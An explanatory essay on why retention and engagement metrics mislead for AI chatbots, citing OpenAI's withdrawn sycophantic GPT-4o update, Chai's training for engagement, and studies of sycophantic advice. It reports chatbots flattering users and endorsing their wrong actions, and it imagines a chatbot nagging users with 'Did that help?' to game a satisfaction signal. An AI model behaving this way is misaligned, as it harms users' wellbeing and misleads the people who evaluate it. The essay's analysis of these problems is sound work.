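# Measuring AI products when users leaving can be a success

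## What usage figures count, and why leaving is ambiguous

Companies that run apps and websites usually judge them by engagement and retention. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in visits, messages, minutes or active days. Retention is the share of new users who are still using the product after a set time. These measures work fairly well for products people want to keep using indefinitely, such as messaging apps. They work less well for an AI chatbot that someone turns to with a problem, since that person may stop using it either because they have got through the problem or because the chatbot didn't help.

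Two invented users, Ruth and Owen, both start using an emotional-support chatbot in January because a dispute at work is keeping each of them awake, and both stop in the second week of February. Ruth used the chatbot to rehearse a talk with her manager, had the talk, and now sleeps well. Owen got the same breathing exercise four times, gave up, and still sleeps badly. Only Ruth's exit is a graduation, meaning that she stopped because she no longer had the need that brought her to the chatbot. But the company holds only the dates of first and last use for each of them, so their exits look the same on a retention chart.

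### The standard measures

A product's daily active users are the distinct people who use it on a given day, and its monthly active users are those who use it at least once in a month. Companies usually publish averages of both. Duolingo's *Form 8-K/A* (2026), a filing by the language-learning company, gives 52.7 million daily and 133.1 million monthly users for the last quarter of 2025, so about 40% of the month's users used the product on an average day. Duolingo counts users with its own software, without outside validation, and warns that other companies may calculate the same measures differently.

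To draw a retention curve, a company takes everyone who started in the same period (a cohort) and plots the share of them still active in each later period. Churn is the share of users who stop in a given period, whatever their reason. Suppose 1,000 people first use a support chatbot in January, and nobody who leaves comes back:

| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active users from the January cohort | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 270 |
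| Retention | 100% | 40% | 30% | 27% |
| Churn since the month before | – | 60% | 25% | 10% |

If each of the 270 people remaining in the cohort in April uses the chatbot on six of the month's 30 days, the cohort contributes an average of 54 daily active users (270 × 6 ÷ 30). Session length is how long a visit lasts, and companies usually report the mean, which a few very heavy users can raise. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot named Ash, found this skew in its counts of sessions, messages and minutes, and used logarithms of all three in its analysis.

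Now suppose the team improves the chatbot, so that 50 people who would have come back in March get what they need in February instead of returning. March retention falls from 30% to 25%, and churn rises from 25% to 37.5%. Someone reading the chart would probably conclude that the update made the product worse.

Small differences in how retention is defined also affect the figures. *Sports Agent* (2026), a paper on a chatbot that answers questions about sports data, measures seven-day retention by counting only users who return exactly seven days after first use. Someone who returns on the sixth and eighth days is counted as lost. Aubakirova (2025), in *The Cinderella "Glass Slipper" Effect*, uses a looser definition that counts a user who returns in any later month, even after a gap. *Sports Agent* reports that seven-day retention in October 2026 was 2.39 times that of an older version in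 July. Some of the gain may be seasonal, because the sporting calendar differs between those months.

### Why companies rely on them

Usage figures are easy to collect because the software that runs a product already logs who opened it and when, whereas finding out whether Ruth is sleeping means asking her weeks later and hoping she answers. Usage figures are also available sooner. The venture investor Andrew Chen, in *Why retention is so hard for new tech products*, explains that teams look at the first day, week and month because they have to make decisions soon, and so tend to neglect annual churn even though it is "incredibly important". Chen says most products lose 90% or more of their users within 30 days, which makes early retention figures informative about whether anybody wants the product at all.

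Rodriguez and Immerman (2025), in *Retention Is All You Need*, make the investors' case for retention. An investor wants to know how much a customer will pay over five years compared with what it cost to win that customer, and they call retention the most important input to that projection. For AI companies, they measure from the third month, once the "AI tourists" who sign up out of curiosity have left, and divide retention at month twelve by retention at month three. If 300 customers remain at month three and 270 at month twelve, the ratio is 90%. They apply it to revenue, which can grow even as customers leave, so their ratio can exceed 100%. Aubakirova, their colleague at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, recommends retention as a "north star", a measure that guides the whole company. Aubakirova notes that almost 35% of the developers who took up Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model in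 its launch month were still using it five months later.

Retention is a reasonable sign of a product's value when the need for it recurs. Customers who pay by the month can leave at any time, so if they stay, the product is probably worth something to them. Kim (2024), in *7 Ways AI-Native Companies Can Improve User Retention*, calls great retention a natural result of delivering a product's core value. That seems right to me as a first guess for a developer who writes code every working day.

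but it does not carry over to Ruth, who got the core value and left. Retention is a proxy, a quantity that companies measure because the thing they really care about is hard to measure, and for a problem that ends the proxy can point the wrong way. Chen half concedes this in observing that normal retention depends on the kind of product: nobody hopes to hear often from a bug alert system, and people rarely consult medical reference guides.

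Companies also set usage counts as goals. In a filing, Duolingo says it aims for 100 million daily users in 2028 and expects to forgo more than $50 million in bookings to make its free version more attractive. The filing also gives a score on Duolingo's own scale at which a learner can get a knowledge job in the new language. A learner who reaches that score and leaves satisfied still lowers the daily user count that Duolingo is trying to raise.

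### Three events that go by the name of leaving

Product teams use "leaving" to mean ending a conversation, using the product less often, or stopping altogether. Users do these for such different reasons that a measure designed for one will be misleading if applied to the others.

People end a conversation because they have their answer, because they are tired or interrupted, or because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them. Few say that they are leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports explicit farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chats, though the share passed half in the longest conversations. The length of conversations is also a poor guide to why they ended. *AI陪伴，聊天时间越长就越好吗？* (倔牛聊陪伴AI, 2026), a Chinese essay on whether longer chats with an AI companion are better, notes that a user might spend three hours writing a story with the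 chatbot, venting after a bad day, repeatedly explaining the same thing to a chatbot that does not understand, or trying to leave while it keeps raising new questions.

People may use a product less because they need it less, have learned to manage alone, or get more done per visit. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a study of voice assistants for older adults in which the researchers had been counting interactions. One participant wanted to know whether there was anything to do or whether the assistant would "just work". The researchers realized that an assistant good enough to anticipate people's needs would look like a failure by their count. People also use a product less when it disappoints them. One young man interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) used to tell his AI companion about almost everything.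 After an argument with his mother, he didn't tell it what had happened, because it kept losing its memory of earlier conversations and he would have had to explain it all again.

There are better data on people who stop using a product altogether, though most come from products older than today's chatbots. In *Beyond Abandonment to Next Steps*, Epstein, Caraway and colleagues (2016) surveyed 193 people who had stopped tracking their exercise, spending or location, and sorted their reasons into six groups: the effort of collecting data, worry about who could see it, discomfort at what it revealed, doubts about its accuracy, a change in circumstances, and having learned enough. The last reason applied to 11.8% of former exercise trackers, 14.3% of former finance trackers and no former location trackers.

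*Characteristics Associated With the Use of the Mindfulness Meditation App Headspace* (Borghouts, Eikey and colleagues, 2025), a survey about a free public program in California, gives a figure in the same range. Of 570 people who gave reasons for abandoning the app, 12.8% no longer needed it and 8.1% did not find it useful. The largest group, 34.7%, already had other ways of looking after their mental health, which is not clear evidence that the app had succeeded or failed. For *Digital Health Applications for Mental Disorders in Germany Among Users and Nonusers*, Höfer, Wasem and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany, where doctors can prescribe such apps, to rate possible reasons for not finishing their program. They most often agreed that they had lacked motivation (55.5%) or that the program was not personal enough (44.7%). Lack of motivation is hard to interpret, since people may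 lose motivation because they feel better or because the app is not helping.

In the American surveys, excluding the location trackers, about 12% to 14% of the people who stopped gave a reason that sounds like graduation. That range may not apply to chatbots, since none of the products was a chatbot and the question differed between the two surveys. It is still enough to rule out the views that every departure is a failure and that most are successes.

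The argument is old in online health care. Eysenbach (2005), in *The Law of Attrition*, described programs that almost nobody finished, including a 12-week course for panic disorder that 12 of 1,161 users completed. Christensen and Mackinnon (2006) replied in *The Law of Attrition Revisited* that some dropouts may be "e-attainers". For example, a young person who has never connected "lousy feelings" with depression may need only one module to recognize them as depression, and may never have intended to do the other four. But they give no count of such people, and a company with a poor product could make the same claim about its dropouts.

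Churn includes people who quit because of how much they were using a product, as well as people who quit because they disliked something about it. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), one teenager describes quitting the companion app Character.AI after spending a whole summer talking to it instead of getting closer to a real relationship. Other teenagers quit because they found the app too censored.

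### Staying or leaving, better or worse

Crossing what people do with how they are faring gives four cases:

| | Getting better | Getting worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps using it** | Someone with long-standing anxiety checks in weekly and copes better at work | A lonely person chats for longer each month and sees friends less |
| **Leaves** | Ruth has the talk with her manager and sleeps again | Owen gives up on the chatbot, looks for no other help and sleeps less |

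Retention separates the rows. What matters to the user is the column.

Some people stop using a product after it has helped them, some stop and do worse, and others keep using it while they get worse. One of Epstein and colleagues' participants took up tracking so that he could run five kilometers without stopping. He felt that it "did its job", and he was still running after he quit tracking. Another stopped tracking because he thought he could manage alone, and found that his workouts suffered. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recount a widely reported case in which a user talked with a chatbot for days on end while their sleep and eating deteriorated. Under a daily active use measure, each of those days would have counted in the product's favor.

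Comparing current and former users at a single point in time does not resolve this ambiguity. Borghouts and colleagues found more distress among current Headspace users than among people who were not using it. The app may not have helped its current users, or people in distress may have had more reason to keep using it.

### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

OpenAI has publicly accepted much of this. On August 4, 2025, some months after withdrawing a ChatGPT update that had made the model too agreeable, it published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, which says, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for.

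In the same statement, OpenAI says it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. It takes a return as evidence that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

The two tests are compatible when each visit concerns a new task. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to explain lab results in March and returns in June to prepare for a hard conversation with a boss (both tasks are OpenAI's examples). Each visit is short and completes a task, and the return in June suggests that the March visit went well.

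The two tests conflict when a person has a single, lasting problem. Another of OpenAI's examples is a person who feels stuck and wants help untangling their thoughts. That person could come back every night for two months with the same problem, producing short visits and a high return rate without making any progress. If one good conversation settles the matter, the person might not return at all, which would count as a lack of usefulness under the second test. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether people come back with a new problem or the old one, and a count of returns does not include that.

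OpenAI argues that its interests and its users' are aligned, because people whom ChatGPT helps will want more help and subscribe "for the long haul". That holds for people with a steady supply of tasks, but Ruth would have cancelled. OpenAI also gives no figure there for how many people leave having done what they came for, though it does report how many people come. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), the company's finance chief, announced record daily and weekly user numbers and explained that habitual use makes the business more predictable. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), the company had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

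### What a measure has to establish

Usage logs can't distinguish Ruth's case from Owen's because they don't record how each of them was doing when they stopped. Anderson and colleagues note that platforms rarely find out whether a conversation helped with the problem that prompted it, because that takes follow-up.

It would also need to know whether the improvement lasts. Ruth's manager may go back on the agreement in April. A graduation is durable if the person does not return with the same unsolved problem within a stated period, which has to be long enough or short enough to suit the problem. Even if Ruth doesn't return, that is weak evidence of a lasting improvement, because she could take the problem to a different chatbot if it came back.

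Disputes at work often blow over, so Ruth might have been sleeping by March even if she had never opened the app. Nobody can observe, for Ruth alone, the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the product. Estimating it requires comparing people who had the chatbot with similar people who did not.

Last, the company has to account for the people it cannot reach. *Attrition Revisited*, a paper on an online alcohol program, separates people who stop using a program from people who stop answering the researchers' questions. Only the second group causes missing data, and for commercial products nearly all the data can be missing. Borghouts and colleagues invited 92,311 people to take the Headspace survey, and about 3% completed it. Statistical methods can show how much the missing answers might matter, but they cannot recover those answers. The people who don't answer also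 probably differ from those who do. In *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, a study of the mental health chatbot Clare, 21 people completed the study, and the 348 who did not had reported more distress. Judging Clare by the 21 would be survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions only from the people who stayed long enough to be measured.

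## How retention targets shape a chatbot's behavior

Any harm from retention figures comes mainly from companies using them to choose which version of a chatbot to release. If the measure counts Ruth's exit as a loss, that choice can change how the chatbot talks to her.

### From ratings to traits

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the model behind ChatGPT. Engineers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, a set of reward signals scores the responses, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Engineers choose how much weight each signal gets.

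A finished candidate model goes through automated tests, safety checks and trials by expert staff. If it does well, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired responses, and usage patterns.

Users' reactions therefore count twice, first as a reward in training and again when the company chooses which version to release. This can make a chatbot more flattering without anyone intending it. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each had raised the share of users who come back the next day by 2%, half of it through better answers and half through more flattery. The A/B test shows the team only the total, so the team ships all five. Flattery alone has then raised returns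 by about 5% (1.01⁵ ≈ 1.051). The same could happen with any other habit that brings people back or keeps them talking, such as ending every reply with a question or making users feel guilty when they say goodbye.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented real case is an update that OpenAI released and withdrew within days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed it in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told them that when OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

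For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, then gave some users the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Staff opened a chat channel to discuss the problem as sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user without justification. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, but its release process included no test for it. Its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

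HH, a new version of ChatGPT, had good test results, but some experienced people had a bad feeling about it, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back for that reason. The company finished releasing it on Friday, April 25. Users complained at once about unearned flattery. One of them asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to go back to GG, a version from late March, and it later described the release of HH as "the wrong call".

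OpenAI traced the flattery to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This account is more about users' approval than retention. The evidence that HH also brought people back more often comes from employees who spoke to the Times. Together, the accounts suggest that approval shaped HH in training and that good usage figures helped it pass the final test. Neither indicates that OpenAI trained the model to maximize return visits.

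HH lasted only a few days because its flattery was so blatant that people mocked it, but milder flattery can stay in a product. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and those included GG, the version OpenAI restored. The company kept GG because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions, so users got the flattery along with the improvements. GG came out before the update that added the new thumbs-up signal, so that signal was probably not the whole cause of the flattery.

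OpenAI promised afterwards to let problems of behavior block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

### A goal of 5% more daily users

The model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, GPT-5, validated users less and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. According to Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), OpenAI's effort to make its model less sycophantic also reduced engagement. (The column's writer discloses having a partner who works at Anthropic.)

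In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he said OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Platformer reports the same target and says that Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, while use of ChatGPT had leveled off.

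OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, described it to the Times in much the same terms as the company's August 2025 statement. But a target for daily users doesn't distinguish healthy engagement from any other kind. If the 270 people left in the January cohort used the support chatbot on 6.3 days a month instead of six, the cohort's daily users would rise by 5%, from 54 to 56.7. They might have found new uses for it or started checking in about the same worry a little more often.

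A retention target also gives a product team a reason to delay features that reduce use. Early in 2025, safety researchers at OpenAI who had studied heavy users suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the idea lapsed for months. Retention may not have been the reason, since some colleagues thought the study behind the suggestion was too small and poorly designed. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

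### How use can rise while benefit falls

People may have come back to HH more often because they got more out of it, so this evidence doesn't prove that the extra use was bad for anyone. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) works out when it is wrong to infer from more use that people are benefiting more. In its example, a party host refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away so they can stop eating.

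In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an impulsive self and a deliberate self share control of one user, and the deliberate self's view counts as what the user really wants. The user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. For a chatbot, an item could be one reply. Each item catches the impulsive self with probability *p*, which they call the content's "moreishness", and the user then moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides, and the user continues only if that self still wants more, which it does with probability *q* after any given item. While its interest lasts, an item is worth *v* to it on average. With every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

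The deliberate self's interest lasts for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items, with a net gain of *v* − *W* on each. After that the impulsive self keeps the user there for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) further items, each of which costs *W* and gives nothing back. The deliberate self foresees all this when it decides whether to open the product. It does so only if the gain from the first stretch covers the loss from the second:

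(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) ≥ *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The left side minus the right side is the user's considered benefit from a visit. The average length of a visit is 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose that *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9. The deliberate self then wants ten replies on average and gains 0.5 from each, or 5 in all. Now let the company make the replies more moreish and change nothing else:

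| Moreishness (*p*) | Average replies per visit | Considered benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Use rises by half while the benefit to the user falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness changes, visits are longest at the setting where the user gains nothing by visiting. If moreishness increases any further, the user goes "cold turkey" and stops visiting. The company would see usage climb steadily and then collapse, with nothing in the earlier usage figures to indicate the coming drop.

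Visits also grow from 10 replies to 15 if *p* stays at 0 and the chatbot becomes worth talking to for longer, raising *q* from 0.9 to about 0.933. In this case, the benefit grows from 5 to 7.5. An A/B test that compares the length of visits could not distinguish this improvement from the moreish version with no benefit.

Moreishness is not always bad, because what draws people in is sometimes also what they value. If *v* rises by 0.4 × *p* in the example, the benefit climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at a *p* of 0.5, then declines. Visits keep getting longer until *p* is nearly 0.9, where the benefit reaches zero, so a company that follows engagement would raise *p* past 0.5 even as the benefit fell.

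The company in this model wants its users to be happy but mistakenly treats use as evidence of happiness, so good intentions alone would not fix the problem. The model fits chatbots only loosely. Kleinberg and colleagues had feeds in mind, and someone talking to a chatbot has to write each message, which may give the deliberate self more chances to intervene. They also assume that users correctly predict what a visit will do for them. Someone who is too optimistic would keep visiting even though the visits left them worse off, and retention would still look fine.

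### Training for retention at Chai Research

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots as friends, mentors and fictional characters, pursued retention openly. Its researchers and their collaborators published the method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes retention as the measure that commercial companies often aim to maximize, but one that is slow to test because a 30-day figure takes 30 days to collect. The researchers needed a quicker measure to train on.

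The team labeled a chatbot's replies in past conversations as good if the user kept talking afterward, or if the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply. They then trained a second, smaller model to predict those labels. Whenever a user wrote a message, the chatbot drafted four replies, the second model scored them, and the user received the one with the highest score. The chatbot was GPT-J, which is very small by today's standards.

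The researchers then gave groups of new users different versions for 30 days. The gains below are relative to a chatbot without the second model:

| What the second model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10% of users would still have been active on day 30 without the method, a 30.3% gain would raise that to about 13%. The version that produced the longest conversations did the least for retention, so one measure of engagement is an imperfect proxy for another. Chai got its best retention by combining a signal that users kept chatting with a signal that they were not dissatisfied.

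That second signal might suggest users were getting something they wanted, which may be all that matters for entertainment. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, requests for new replies, star ratings and retention, none of which would show whether someone who came to the app lonely was less lonely on day 30.

### What people prefer when they ask for advice

About 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other problems between people, according to an internal OpenAI document obtained by The New York Times and described in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026). The article also reports a warning from OpenAI's researchers that the chatbot's relationship advice can inflame emotions. The answer people most want to hear on these subjects is often not the most useful one.

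In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how people are affected when AI agrees with them. They first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

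Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 people each recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot was told to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint with the same title).

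After the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who had talked to the critical one, a difference of about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people who received agreement rated themselves 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, half of those who had received agreement apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had not. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgment.

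People still preferred the agreeable chatbot. In the live chat, they rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

These experiments had no neutral version, so part of the 13% may come from people's dislike of a chatbot that scolded them. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right. But if a company compared the two versions by return rate, the agreeable one would still win, whether people were avoiding criticism or seeking praise. A stated intention after one session is weak evidence of what people will do next month, but the daily returns to HH suggest that the preference carries over into behavior.

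An agreeable chatbot might have assured Ruth that her manager was entirely to blame and that she didn't owe anyone a conversation, instead of helping her rehearse the talk with her manager. She would probably have enjoyed that more, but she would still have been losing sleep in March, which would have given her a reason to keep opening the app.

### Why training falls back on approval

Companies could in principle reward responses that helped Ruth sleep, but Anderson and colleagues explain why they don't. Companies usually train a chatbot by asking people which of two responses they prefer, then making responses like the preferred one more likely. They can collect these judgments cheaply and immediately. The outcomes that matter in someone's life take weeks to appear, and the company may never learn of them. By then, other events have also affected those outcomes.

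Suppose Ruth received 40 replies in January and February. After each one, the company could immediately record whether she pressed thumbs-up and whether she carried on. Her sleep in March would provide only one signal for all 40 replies, and it would not show which ones had helped. Engineers call this a credit-assignment problem. The longer the company waits for feedback, the sparser and noisier it becomes, and training comes to favor whatever signal is plentiful.

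Judging replies one at a time also misses harm that builds up slowly. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, even though no single reply deserves a low rating. Rewarding each turn also gives the chatbot no incentive to end a conversation.

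One proposed way to supply the missing signal is to train a model to predict, from part of a conversation, how things will eventually turn out for the person, and to use its predictions as a reward before the outcome is known. Chai Research did something similar with a different label, which its model learned from usage logs. A model that predicts whether the user will be better off would need follow-up data.

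Defenders of the current approach could argue that training on general preferences produces assistants that are widely usable, not confrontational, and close to what most users want. An assistant that put long-term well-being first might seem intrusive or preachy, and people might abandon it. The complaints about GPT-5 lend some support to that worry. Defenders could add that OpenAI's main reward signal had restrained sycophancy until other changes weakened it, so OpenAI could fix the problem by weighting its reward signals better and testing for flattery, without adopting a new objective.

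Anderson and colleagues reply that they don't want to replace the default, and they agree that immediate preference is a reasonable target for coding or summarizing. They propose that each provider offer at least one widely available mode that users choose for themselves and that the provider trains and evaluates for longer-term outcomes. They also reject relying on product features alone, because a reminder to take a break works against a model rewarded in training for keeping people pleased.

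The reply addresses the objection about preachy assistants, since only users who asked for the new mode would get it. But it doesn't change the default, which is where OpenAI released HH. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the agreeable chatbot as objective and fair. People who already believe they are getting honest advice have little reason to look for a mode that offers it.

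## Measuring the end of a conversation

Search engine companies faced this problem years before chatbot companies did. Their engineers treated a click on a result as a sign that the user had found something useful, and a search without a click as a failure. But someone who types "1 USD in GBP" and sees the exchange rate at the top of the results page has no reason to click.

### Searches that end without a click

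Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, coined the term "good abandonment" for an abandoned query where the results page itself met the user's need. They counted a query as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor entered another query for 24 hours. They took 3,600 abandoned queries from Google's logs for one week in the autumn of 2008 and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each one. In the United States, the answer was yes or maybe for 54.8% of the queries from phones and 31.8% of those from PCs. The lowest figure was 19.0%, for PCs in Japan.

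These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers had only the words of each query and could not ask people what they had wanted. They then checked the pages Google returned and found that, among queries a page could have answered, Google's page clearly or possibly answered 70% on phones and 56% on PCs. In one unanswered case, someone searched for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport and the page gave no fare. If that person gave up, the log would look the same as that of someone who got an exchange rate and left happy.

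In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016) tried to tell satisfied users from dissatisfied ones by how they handled the screen before they left. They gave 60 people five small tasks, such as finding the score of a recent game, and asked how satisfied they were after each. The researchers used the part of the page visible at each moment to estimate how long people read the answer box and how far they scrolled. Satisfied people tended to read the answer box for longer relative to its size, and dissatisfied people tended to scroll more. Total time on the page was not significantly related to satisfaction.

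A classifier that combined these signals with the history of the search, such as whether the user had rephrased it, correctly classified 75% of the abandoned queries. This was a modest improvement over calling every query a failure, which would have been right 68% of the time because people were dissatisfied with 313 of the 461 queries. People were also dissatisfied with about four in ten of the queries that the classifier labeled satisfactory. On a larger set of real queries, which paid judges had labeled from screenshots, its accuracy was 68%, compared with 55% for calling every query a failure.

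Williams and colleagues could have reached 78% on their own participants by adding signals that the search engine controls, such as whether the page shows a weather box. They left those out because a system rewarded for satisfied-looking searches could learn to show weather boxes to everyone. The danger is greater with a chatbot, which writes half the transcript. If a company counts "thanks, that helped" as a success, training could teach the chatbot to keep asking "Did that help?" until the user says yes.

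### The Bing bug

The two main long-term goals of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave some users in an experiment very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now more useful relative to the results.

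To see what had gone wrong, Kohavi and colleagues split the count into parts. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity, so for any month:

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

Here is how three versions of a search engine might compare, with invented numbers:

| Version | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
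| Normal | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| With the bug | 10 | 2.2 | 22 |
| With better results | 11 | 1.8 | 19.8 |

The version with the bug ranks first on queries per user, and the version with better results ranks last. Kohavi and colleagues recommended aiming for more sessions per user, because satisfied people come back with their next question, and for fewer queries in each session, provided that people complete their tasks. That condition is needed because people also make fewer queries when they give up, which is the problem Li and colleagues had run into.

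As with return visits to ChatGPT, more sessions are a good sign when people come back with new questions. A search engine rarely creates those questions, but a support chatbot can affect how often a person needs support. Suppose one version helps Ruth prepare for the talk with her manager in three sessions of 20 messages each. Another soothes her every night for a month, in 30 sessions of eight messages each. The second version has ten times as many sessions, each less than half as long, so it scores better on both of Bing's criteria even though the dispute at work continues.

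Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks instead of sessions, but had no good way to identify tasks. Counting tasks would make Ruth's 30 nights one task, which would remove the second version's advantage. The count still wouldn't show whether she had finished the task, and a chatbot that gave her new things to worry about would raise the count.

### Inferring success from a transcript

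The usage figures for the voice assistants for older adults described earlier had a similar fault to Bing's. In *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, Zubatiy, Mathur and colleagues explain that commands the assistant failed to understand counted as interactions, as did retries. As a result, some of the heaviest users were unhappy. In a 20-week trial of medication reminders with seven people who had mild cognitive impairment and their care partners, about 38% of interactions came from misunderstandings, as when someone asked the assistant why it thought they hadn't taken a pill.

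The researchers' newer assistant, which uses a large language model, checks in with people twice a day. Someone who hears the reminder and needs nothing more leaves no interaction in the log, and neither does someone who was out of the room. So fewer interactions may mean that the assistant worked or that it never reached the person. The team now talks with participants every week to find out which.

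A transcript holds more information than a count. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of software developers' prompts, judges each AI response by what the developer writes next. It counts an affirmation followed by a related request as satisfaction, and a complaint as dissatisfaction. If the developer just changes the subject, the label is "cannot judge". No message follows the last response in a conversation, so this method can't assess the response that matters most for understanding why somebody left. Such feedback also has limited value for training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of the feedback improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer and more complex ones.

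A second model can also read the whole conversation and rate the user's likely satisfaction from 1 to 5. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt for this, with instructions to consider whether the user probably achieved their goal. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) tests predictions of satisfaction with each response, including the last. But users can be satisfied with a conversation that didn't accomplish anything.

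*GAUGE* (2026) shows how large that gap can be. A panel of people rated 150 transcripts of AI agents doing tasks whose success the researchers could check. Of the conversations the panel found satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, almost the same as the failure rate of the whole sample (57.3%). Ratings of helpfulness, and of whether the rater would return, didn't predict success any better. An automated check of whether the task was resolved did much better. Only 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed, in a set where 40.2% failed overall. The users in these transcripts were simulated, so the study doesn't show whether people who needed the tasks done would have noticed more of the failures.

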